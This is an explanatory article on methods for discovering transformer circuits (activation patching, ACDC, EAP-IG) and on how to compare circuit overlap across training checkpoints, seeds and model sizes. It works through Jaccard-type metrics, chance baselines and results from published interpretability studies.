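# Comparing circuits across training checkpoints and models of different sizes

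## What it means for two circuits to be the same

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. In language models, they often look for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on one task, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers usually find a circuit in a single trained model and would like to know how far the result extends to other checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved earlier or later in training), other seeds (models with the same design and data but different random starting weights), and larger or smaller models. There is often no given way to match the parts of one model to the parts of another, so "they have the same circuit" can mean several things, and two circuits may be the same in one sense but not in another.

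### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token that could come next.

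*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each component reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 can therefore read the output of a head in layer 2 directly, without any component in between relaying it.

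This gives a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later component that can read its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 11,467 in Pythia-160m, which has the same number of layers and heads. (Pythia is a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training.) Most of that gap comes from how the inputs to a head are counted. A head has three inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it moves. The larger count treats them as three separate endpoints, while the smaller treats them as one. Both graphs are legitimate, but an edge into a head means something different in each, so anyone comparing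 edge lists has to put them in the same convention first.

### Finding a circuit by patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced what has become the standard example, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The paper scored the task mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For GPT-2 small, it proposed a three-step procedure (find the names, drop any that occurs twice, output what remains) and assigned each step to a type of attention head. Duplicate-token heads signal that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) reduce later heads' attention to "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

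Researchers use activation patching to find which components take part in a circuit. They run the model on the clean prompt and on a corrupted one, storing every component's output each time. The corrupted prompt might, for example, replace the second "John" with a third name, so that "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. They then run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its value from the corrupted run and let everything downstream recompute. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, that component carried something the task needs. To test an edge instead of a node, they overwrite only what one component passes to one other component.

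Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call patching corrupted values into a clean run noising and the reverse denoising, and warn that the two can find different components. Suppose a component C works only if A and B are both intact. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all, while denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupt. If C instead needs only one of A and B, noising A has no visible effect because B still supplies the signal, but denoising any of the three restores the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this sort in GPT-2 small, so the choice of direction can determine whether a redundant head is included in the circuit.

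The corrupted prompt matters as much, because two "IOI circuits" found with different corruptions are circuits for slightly different tasks. Hanna and colleagues make a third name the giver. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) instead makes Mary the giver, which changes the correct answer to "John". By Heimersheim and Nanda's breakdown, the third name exposes components that detect a repeated name, while the switch to Mary exposes components that represent which name is the indirect object and where it appears.

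Tens of thousands of edges are too many to test by hand, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's, using KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If corrupting an edge adds less than a threshold τ to the divergence, ACDC deletes the edge permanently and continues with the smaller graph. In the IOI case, ACDC should keep an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, because corrupting it makes the model more likely to predict "John", and should delete an edge from a head that only tracks punctuation. Each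 decision depends on the deletions before it, so the order in which the algorithm visits edges can also affect the circuit.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which gets expensive as models grow. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates the effect of all edges together. For an edge from node *u* to node *v* the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

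Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and the corrupted prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. The score multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the sensitivity of the loss to *v*'s input. It averages the gradient over several points because the gradient at the clean prompt alone can be near zero even where the full change from clean to corrupted would greatly affect the loss. Hanna and colleagues use five points on the path between the two prompts ($m = 5$), then build the circuit greedily from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

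ACDC tests each edge in a graph it has already pruned, while EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model. If a model has redundant heads, the two methods may well keep different ones.

### Faithfulness and the size of a circuit

A list of edges is worth studying only if it does roughly what the model does. Faithfulness measures this. One corrupts everything outside the circuit, runs the model on clean prompts, and sees how much of the task behaviour is left:

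$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *M* is the task metric. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully corrupted model 0 and the circuit 3.2, then faithfulness is 0.8.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), points out that researchers use the word "circuit" with two different aims. Some want the parts that help the model do the task well, while others want every part with a strong effect, including those that push against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right answer on IOI, and a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1, which means it outperforms the full model. That is a good result under the first aim but a bad one under the second.

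Faithfulness alone doesn't determine where to stop adding edges. Tigges and colleagues take the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the model's performance, searching between a single edge and 5% of all edges. Hanna and colleagues look for a circuit that reaches at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges. ACDC has no performance target, and its threshold τ determines the circuit's size indirectly. Any such cutoff turns a continuous ranking into a yes-or-no decision for each edge. Suppose an edge ranks 190th at one checkpoint and 210th at the next, and the circuit needs 200 edges both times. The edge drops out of the second circuit even though its effect has hardly changed.

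Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single size cutoff by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it, and computing the area under the curve. This works well for ranking discovery methods. It is less useful for checking whether two particular circuits share their parts, because that requires a definite list of parts for each circuit.

### Checkpoints, seeds and sizes

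Components keep their labels between two checkpoints of one training run. Head 7.4 (layer 7, head 4) at a late checkpoint is the same block of weights as head 7.4 at an early one, after more updates, so the lists of components in the two circuits can be compared directly. However, a head's function can change during training. A head that copied names may come to do something else, while another head in the same layer takes over the copying.

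Two seeds share an architecture, so their labels look just as comparable, and they are not. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write out the reason. The output of an attention layer with *h* heads is a sum,

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i(X)\, X\, W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

where $A_i(X)$ is the attention pattern of head *i* and the two weight matrices fix what it moves and where it writes. Renumbering the heads only reorders the terms. A layer of 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, orderings that all compute exactly the same function, and a training run has no reason to land on one of them in particular. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay on when findings about one language model extend to another, adds that the layer itself is not arbitrary in this way, because layers run in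 sequence. So across seeds "layer 7" still means something and "head 4" does not.

The symmetry shows that the numbering of heads is arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee that some renumbering will make two seeds agree. Whether each head in one model has a counterpart in the other has to be tested empirically.

Li and Shen list further symmetries. One is permuting the hidden units inside an MLP block, which matters when comparing neurons but not when the whole block is a single node. Another is rotating the entire residual stream, which requires first moving the normalisation layers' learned weights into neighbouring layers, and rotating every component's reading and writing weights to match. A direction that represents "this name is repeated" in one model therefore need not have the same coordinates in another.

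For models of different sizes even the pretence of a shared numbering goes. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the dimensions of five Pythia models:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 48 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 144 | 11,467 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 384 | 80,581 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 128 | 10,009 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 384 | 80,581 |

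Pythia-410m has a head 20.12, but Pythia-1b, which has more parameters and a third as many heads, has no head with that label. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of layers and heads per layer, so one could compute the overlap between their circuits, but it would mean no more than the overlap between circuits in two models trained from different seeds. Relative depth can still be compared (halfway up is layer 12 of 24 or layer 8 of 16), but it is a coarse guide. The number of heads that do a job can also vary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers (2025)* shows that one head equals the sum of two heads that share its attention pattern and split its output between them in any proportion. A larger model could therefore use two heads where a smaller one uses one, without computing anything different.

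### Four meanings of "same"

The definition that seems strictest is that the same numbered nodes or edges appear in both circuits. The usual score is Jaccard overlap, the number of shared parts divided by the number found in either circuit. This works well for checkpoints from one training run. Comparing models trained from different seeds requires matching their heads first, and models of different sizes usually have no corresponding parts to count.

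Two circuits can be considered the same if their components play the same roles, regardless of where those components are in the model. Two indirect object identification (IOI) circuits match by this definition if each has heads that detect the repeated name, heads that suppress it and heads that copy the other name. Researchers then need a test for each role that doesn't depend on the head's index.

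In a third sense, two circuits are the same if their components pass the same features to one another. A feature here is a direction in a model's activations that a learned dictionary represents as one unit of meaning, and two circuits have the same features if they use matching directions for the same things. Comparing directions across models requires a way to align their different coordinates, such as a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary for several models.

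Finally, two circuits may run the same algorithm, which requires more than giving the same answers. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the example of checking whether a list of *n* numbers, each between 1 and *n*, is a permutation of 1 to *n*. One algorithm sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, *n*. Another looks for duplicates, because a list without any must include every number in the range. Both always give the right answer. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

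*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), the paper behind the essay, draws on neurophysiology for a related list of five criteria. The functional criterion, which Trott treats as the minimum, is close to sameness of role. The positional criterion is a looser form of sameness of parts, based on absolute or relative depth. The relational criterion is that components connect to one another in similar ways, and the configurational criterion is that they occupy similar regions of weight or activation space. The developmental criterion is that components appear at a similar point in training. It concerns a circuit's history more than its make-up and has no counterpart among the four meanings above.

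Two circuits can be the same by one definition and different by another. In an invented example, models X and Y have the same architecture but different seeds, and each solves IOI with three heads. X uses heads 2.0, 4.3 and 6.1, and Y uses heads 2.5, 4.3 and 6.7. The circuits share one of five distinct heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.2, and even that match is a coincidence of numbering. But the heads play the same three roles in both models. The layer-2 head detects the repeated name, the layer-4 head suppresses it and the layer-6 head copies the other name.

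But if the detector in X writes the position of the repeated name ("the second person mentioned") and the detector in Y writes the name itself ("John"), their features differ, even though the difference wouldn't show on ordinary prompts. We can reveal it by running each model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and patching the detector's output into a run on the original sentence, where Mary comes first. In X, the patched signal marks the first person mentioned, Mary, so the model suppresses her name and answers "John". In Y, the signal still marks John, so the answer stays "Mary".

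Suppose X is trained for longer and head 2.0 comes to write the name instead of the position. The early and late circuits of X have identical parts (an overlap of 1) and identical roles, but their features differ just as those of X and Y did. Whether the algorithm has changed depends on how finely one describes it. It is the same throughout if described as "find the names, drop the repeated one, output the rest", but it changes if the description includes how the first step marks the repeated name. Sun and Toneva build this dependence into their definitions by tying every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction, because equivalence defined without one is pathological.

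## How overlap scores work and what chance alone produces

Overlap scores treat a circuit as a list of parts and measure how much two lists have in common. They can compare circuits from different checkpoints of one training run, or circuits in a single model for two tasks or from two runs of circuit discovery. The scores are easy to misread because very different pairs of circuits can have the same score, and because even two lists picked at random overlap by an amount that depends mostly on their lengths.

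### Five ways to score an overlap

Let circuit A have $a$ edges and circuit B have $b$, with $s$ edges in both. Three scores need only these counts:

$$J = \frac{s}{a+b-s} \qquad D = \frac{2s}{a+b} \qquad C = \frac{s}{\min(a,b)}$$

$J$ is Jaccard overlap. $D$ is the Dice coefficient, the shared edges as a fraction of the average circuit size. $C$ is containment, the shared edges as a fraction of the smaller circuit. Here are two invented pairs of circuits in a graph of 10,000 edges:

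| | Equal-sized pair | Nested pair |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in A | 500 | 500 |
| Edges in B | 500 | 1,500 |
| Shared edges | 250 | 500 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Containment | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If A came from an early checkpoint and B from a late one, the equal-sized pair would mean that training had replaced half the circuit, while the nested pair would mean that the circuit had grown without losing any edges. Jaccard is the same for both pairs, and so is Dice, so only containment distinguishes them. When two circuits differ in size, their Jaccard score can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, because they can't share more edges than the smaller one has. The highest score the nested pair could get is therefore 0.33.

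Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a real example close to the nested pair. They found circuits made of individual MLP neurons for two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the ARC Challenge circuit has 173 neurons and the ARC Easy circuit has 460, so their Jaccard overlap can be at most 0.38. The paper reports an overlap of at least 0.35 for this pair in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, that requires more than 90% of the ARC Challenge neurons to also be in the ARC Easy circuit.

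Containment has the opposite weakness. Adding to the larger circuit can raise the score but never lower it, and a "circuit" made up of the whole model contains every other circuit completely. Containment is worth reporting only alongside the sizes of both circuits.

Dice can be calculated from Jaccard as $D = 2J/(1+J)$, so the two always rank pairs in the same order, but Dice is higher for any partial overlap. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for IOI with those it uses for Colored Objects, a task about naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier. They report that the tasks share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. This is a Jaccard overlap, because the 32 heads include four that are only in the IOI circuit and three that are only in the Colored Objects circuit. The same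 result is 88% as Dice and 89% as containment. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact solution for quantifying overlap.

None of these scores depends on how strongly an edge affects the output. An edge that barely passed the cutoff counts as much as the most important edge in the model. Weighted Jaccard uses the scores from circuit discovery instead of a yes or no. If edge $e$ scores $x_e$ in one circuit and $y_e$ in the other, then

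$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(|x_e|, |y_e|)}{\sum_e \max(|x_e|, |y_e|)}$$

Suppose two circuits share one edge that scores 5 in both, and each also has five edges of its own that score 0.1. Plain Jaccard is 1/11, or 0.09, while weighted Jaccard is 5/6, or 0.83, so a few strong edges can determine most of the weighted score. If one model's scores are double the other's, weighted Jaccard is only 0.5 even though the pattern is the same, so one should first divide each model's scores by their total. Because weighted Jaccard uses absolute values, it also counts an edge as shared when the edge supports the right answer in one circuit and opposes it in the other. Plain Jaccard does the same whenever the discovery method selects edges by absolute score, as EAP-IG does.

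Rank correlation compares two models without extracting a circuit from either. The method ranks every edge in the graph by its score in each model and correlates the two rankings, usually with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. This avoids the arbitrary cutoff, but it gives every position in the ranking equal weight, and most edges do nothing for the task. In the 10,000-edge graph, suppose both models rank the same top 500 edges in the same order, but the other 9,500 are in random order. The 500-edge circuits are identical, yet ρ is only 0.14. If the rankings instead agree except that the top 500 edges and the next 500 swap places as blocks, ρ is 0.998 even though the circuits share no edges.

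Li and Subramani find a smaller gap of this kind when they compare EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), a similar method that replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve attribution from layer to layer. In two Llama-3.2-3B models, the methods' component scores correlate at 0.39 to 0.61 depending on the task, but the circuits overlap by 0.15 to 0.45.

### The overlap of two random selections

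Suppose a discovery method picked parts without any regard to the task. It selects a fraction $p$ of the graph for circuit A and, independently, a fraction $q$ for circuit B. Any given part is in both circuits with probability $pq$ and in at least one with probability $p + q - pq$. Multiplying each by the number of parts in the graph gives the expected number of shared parts and the expected size of the union. The number of parts cancels when we divide one by the other:

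$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

(This is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is tiny in large graphs.) For circuits of equal size the formula reduces to $p/(2-p)$:

| Share of the graph in each circuit | Jaccard expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.43 |
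| 90% | 0.82 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.43 is about 17 times the chance level when each circuit contains 5% of the graph's edges, but equals the chance level when each contains 60%. The equal-sized pair above would share about 25 edges by chance, and random selections of that size would share between 15 and 35 about 95% of the time. The pair shares 250, far above that range. The containment expected by chance is the fraction of the graph's edges in the larger circuit, which is 0.05 for the equal-sized pair and 0.15 for the nested pair.

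Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 at the level of individual parameters and measured what share of one task's circuit was also in another's. For circuits containing 5% of the parameters, the overlap between tasks was 13% to 18%. The overlap between these circuits and a random 5% of parameters was 5%, to within 0.03 percentage points. For circuits containing half of the parameters, the overlap between tasks was 58% to 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

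Whether the small or the large circuits look more alike depends on the correction for chance. The large circuits have higher raw overlap percentages, but the small ones overlap at 2.6 to 3.6 times the chance rate, compared with about 1.2 times for the large ones. Ratios to chance make sparse circuits look more alike because their chance overlap is close to zero. Another common correction takes the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess, $(\text{observed} - \text{chance})/(1 - \text{chance})$. By this measure the large circuits are more alike, at 0.16 to 0.22 compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for the small ones. No correction is neutral, so a paper that compares circuits of different densities should give the observed and chance values side by side.

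### Nodes and edges in GPT-2 small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for two different circuits for each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small by penalizing the reuse of edges. They call these circuits sheaves, a stricter kind of circuit that has to work with everything outside it set to zero. For IOI, the two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, so their edge overlap is 4.1%. Their node overlap is 64.2%.

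It would be natural to conclude that the circuits use mostly the same components and wire them differently, and Chen and colleagues do say that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components. But the node figure depends heavily on density. The paper lists two columns headed "Node D.", which it doesn't define. They are almost certainly node densities, because "Edge D." elsewhere in the paper matches the number of edges in a circuit divided by the 32,491 in the graph. On that reading, the IOI circuits contain 67.7% and 73.0% of all nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 54%. The same calculation works for every task (the agreement tasks test grammar, and docstring completion is a coding task):

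| Task | Node density, A and B | Node overlap by chance | Node overlap found | Edge overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 67.7%, 73.0% | 54% | 64.2% | 4.1% |
| BLiMP (grammar benchmark) | 76.7%, 77.1% | 62% | 66.9% | 5.1% |
| Pronoun gender agreement | 62.8%, 76.0% | 52% | 62.1% | 6.2% |
| Pronoun number agreement | 66.4%, 74.7% | 54% | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 57.9%, 54.2% | 39% | 55.3% | 5.8% |
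| … with irregular nouns | 51.1%, 60.4% | 38% | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| … with an adjective | 71.5%, 66.7% | 53% | 67.2% | 7.5% |
| … with both | 76.2%, 64.8% | 54% | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Docstring completion | 89.0%, 88.0% | 79% | 93.0% | 11.0% |

Node overlap is above chance for every task, but only by 4 to 18 percentage points. Most of the 64.2% overlap for IOI would occur even if the two circuits were unrelated.

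The edge overlap needs the reverse correction. The two IOI circuits contain 3.56% and 3.97% of all edges, so chance predicts about 46 shared edges, an overlap of 1.9%. They share 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The difference is small in absolute terms, but 96 is about twice the expected number and well outside the range that random selection would normally produce. The penalty also lowered the overlap. Two IOI circuits found without it overlap by 18.5%, about twelve times chance at the average size of such circuits. The paper doesn't give the edge densities of the pairs for the other eight tasks, but if they were typical of its circuits for those tasks, edge overlap was roughly four to ten times chance.

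The 54% baseline for node overlap assumes that nodes are selected at random, but one could also select edges at random. If each head counts as one node, 1,158 random edges would touch nearly all of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two such circuits would share almost all their nodes, well above the 64.2% overlap actually found. Compared with these random circuits, the real ones leave out many more components.

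Chance also affects a score differently when it covers more than two circuits. Chen and colleagues ran the search for IOI circuits 20 times without the penalty, changing only its random starting point, and divided the number of edges found in all 20 runs by the number found in any. They got 20 out of 6,560, or 0.30%. A score like this falls with every added run. If a circuit had a stable core of 100 edges and each run had a 90% chance of finding any one of them, only about 12 would appear in all 20 runs. Random selections of the same size would share no edges, and their union would be around 15,000 edges. The 20 circuits are therefore much more alike than 0.30% suggests, though the score is still evidence against a large core that every run finds.

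### Stricter baselines

Under uniform chance, every part is equally likely to be selected. In real circuits some parts are more likely than others, because a circuit has to connect the input to the output and discovery methods tend to favour certain layers and kinds of component. A stricter baseline keeps one such property of the two circuits fixed and randomises everything else.

A layer-preserving baseline sorts the edges into groups by the layers they connect, such as all edges from layer 2 to layer 9. It then reshuffles each circuit's edges within each group. If group $k$ has $N_k$ edges, of which $a_k$ are in circuit A and $b_k$ in circuit B, the expected number of shared edges is

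$$\sum_k \frac{a_k b_k}{N_k}$$

Suppose the two circuits in the equal-sized pair both take all their edges from the same 1,000-edge region of the graph. Chance alone would then produce an expected overlap of 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 250 edges, which is exactly the number they share. Although this overlap is 13 times what uniform chance predicts, it would show only that both circuits are in the same region. The two IOI circuits from Chen and colleagues overlap mostly in the early layers, so a baseline that accounts for region might explain part of their excess over chance.

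A baseline that preserves component type uses the same formula with different groups, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani use a similar control when they measure how far accuracy falls after removing a circuit. They compare that drop with the drop from removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

A degree-preserving baseline fixes how many edges enter and leave each node. Each step takes two edges from a circuit, say from *u* to *v* and from *w* to *x*, and replaces them with edges from *u* to *x* and from *w* to *v*, provided that the graph allows both and the circuit has neither already. Many such swaps randomize the connections. This baseline matters when the same node is a hub in both circuits. For example, if an early MLP block has 150 possible outgoing edges and each circuit uses 100 of them, the circuits must share at least 50 of those edges,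 whatever their other edges are.

A stricter baseline removes from the score any similarity in what it holds fixed, so it isn't always better. For example, if two checkpoints both do the copying step of IOI in layers 9 and 10, a layer-preserving baseline removes that real similarity. This baseline suits the claim that particular connections survived training, but uniform chance is the fairer comparison for the weaker claim that the circuit stayed in the same part of the model.

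### Different tasks as a second baseline

Another baseline is the overlap between circuits for different tasks in the same model. It accounts for any tendency of the discovery method to select certain components regardless of the task, and researchers don't have to list those tendencies in advance.

Li and Subramani did this for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the two ARC sets. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores, then built the task's circuit from the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. In the two Gemma-2 models, circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard overlap of between 0.62 and 1.00. Boolean logic and IOI had identical circuits. A component overlap of 0.8 between the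 IOI circuits at two checkpoints of one of these models would therefore be no evidence that the model had kept a mechanism specific to IOI.

MLP blocks are the main reason. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks the MLP blocks far above most heads. The addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. Circuits for the other five tasks contain about 21 MLP blocks on average. With only 26 to choose from, such a circuit has to share about 19 with the addition circuit, and the actual average is 20 shared components. Llama-3.2-3B, with 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, leaves more room for circuits to differ. The values below, calculated from the average counts that Li and Subramani report, compare the addition circuit with those of the other five tasks:

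| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 24 MLP blocks, 0 heads | 28 MLP blocks, 29 heads |
| Jaccard by uniform chance | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Jaccard by chance, preserving component type | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard found | 0.74 | 0.29 |

In both models, most of the overlap follows from the number of MLP blocks in each circuit. But the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI contain the same 21 of 26 MLP blocks, and two random sets of that size would hardly ever be identical.

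It is less clear why MLP blocks score so highly for every task. Li and Subramani suggest that they do general work that any later computation needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge or putting tokens into a usable form. The scores are also high partly because circuits list whole blocks. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons and both circuits would still list the same block. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six circuits, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task is.

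Removing the circuits confirms that the shared components aren't specific to a task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

Overlaps are lower when the parts are individual neurons. Apart from the two ARC sets, no pair of tasks in any model had a neuron overlap above 0.19. The overlap expected from uniform chance is also much lower. The addition circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 851 of the model's 239,616 neurons and shares about 25 of them with the circuit for each of the other tasks, compared with about 9 expected by chance. In this case, a Jaccard overlap of under 0.01 is nearly three times chance.

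Low overlap between tasks could also mean that the circuits are unstable. A neuron circuit covers only 3.9% of the top-scoring neurons for a typical example of its own task (the median across models and tasks), compared with 88.6% for component circuits. However, removing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, so at least some of the difference between neuron circuits reflects the task rather than instability.

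The choice of tasks also affects this baseline, because related tasks may share components when the model solves them in similar ways. Merullo and colleagues interpret the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects as reuse of one general procedure, in which the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. Their circuits contain only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated the figure. They contrast this with the circuit for a year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, which shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in that model. Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Comparing against one unrelated task begins to separate the two, but comparing against several would give a firmer baseline.

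The discovery method has to stay the same across all the circuits being compared. For a single task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Comparing one checkpoint's EAP-IG circuit with another's RelP circuit would therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods.

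## Overlap measured during pretraining

Until 2024, researchers mostly tracked mechanisms through training in toy models and small encoders. Some of those models were trained on 50 million tokens or fewer, and their components looked fixed once they had formed. Tigges and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) tracked circuits in the Pythia models across 300 billion tokens and found that the components kept changing. Later checkpoint studies also compare each circuit with a reference, usually the circuit at the end of training, but they choose the edges differently or count something other than the components of one circuit.

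### The Pythia study

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first 11 come at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come 1,000 steps apart. A step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the later intervals cover 2.1 billion each. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the two largest because of the cost, on four tasks:

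| Task | What the model has to do | Corrupted prompt | Examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives the drink | That person gives it instead | 70 | Logit difference |
| Gendered pronoun | Continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" | Uses a name of the other gender | 70 | Logit difference |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | Start year ends in 01 | 200 | Probability difference |
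| Subject–verb agreement | Continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 | Probability difference |

They scored the edges with EAP-IG and used binary search to look for the smallest circuit that met their 80% performance target with at most 5% of the edges. Binary search repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, then discards the larger sizes if that circuit meets the target and the smaller sizes if it doesn't. This is sure to find the smallest circuit only if performance never falls as edges are added. Performance can fall, because some edges make the right answer less likely, so the search could return different sizes at two checkpoints with nearly the same ranking of edges.

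The earliest circuits mean little because each is meant to recover 80% of the model's IOI performance, and the model can't do IOI yet. That ability appears within roughly the first 3% of training.

### Three curves from the same circuits

The paper has three plots of circuit similarity over training. One compares each circuit's nodes with those at earlier checkpoints and smooths the result. In this plot, larger models generally have higher overlap and fewer abrupt drops, while Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m are the most volatile. The gendered-pronoun circuit still changes substantially late in training.

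Another plot, without smoothing, compares each circuit's nodes with those of the final circuit. It trends upward but fluctuates more, which Tigges and colleagues interpret as components swapping at every checkpoint. The remaining plot also compares each circuit with the final one, but uses weighted Jaccard over edges. Its curve is smoother, climbs slowly and stays high at the end.

The two comparisons with the final circuit are consistent if most of the swapping involves components that barely affect the task, since weighted Jaccard gives those components almost no weight. But the two plots differ in both the unit compared and the weighting, so they can't establish this by themselves. Plotting unweighted edge overlap as well would show how much of the smoothness comes from the weighting.

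Some of the swapping is probably unrelated to training. Bayat Makou and colleagues found edge overlaps of only 0.37 to 0.79 between circuits found on different inputs to the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that only seven edges appear in more than 80% of 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with different discovery settings.

### Reference checkpoint and spacing

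A curve that compares every circuit with the final one ends at 1, because the last comparison is between the final circuit and itself. It will usually rise before that, even if the circuit never stabilizes. Suppose a circuit always has the same number of nodes, and at each checkpoint a random 5% of them are replaced by nodes the circuit hasn't used before. Neighbouring circuits then overlap by 0.90, circuits ten checkpoints apart by 0.43, and circuits fifty apart by 0.04. Measured against the final circuit, overlap stays near zero for most of a 143-checkpoint run and then climbs steeply, even though the replacement rate is constant.

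The shape of the curve is more informative than its direction. The curve is steepest at the very end if the circuit is replaced steadily, but rises and then flattens if the circuit settles early. The weighted edge curve in the Pythia study stays high at the end, which looks more like settling. This could be partly because the learning rate is usually lowered during training, so equally spaced checkpoints differ less and less.

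A more direct test compares pairs of checkpoints the same distance apart, some early in training and some late. If the late pairs overlap more, the circuit is changing more slowly by then.

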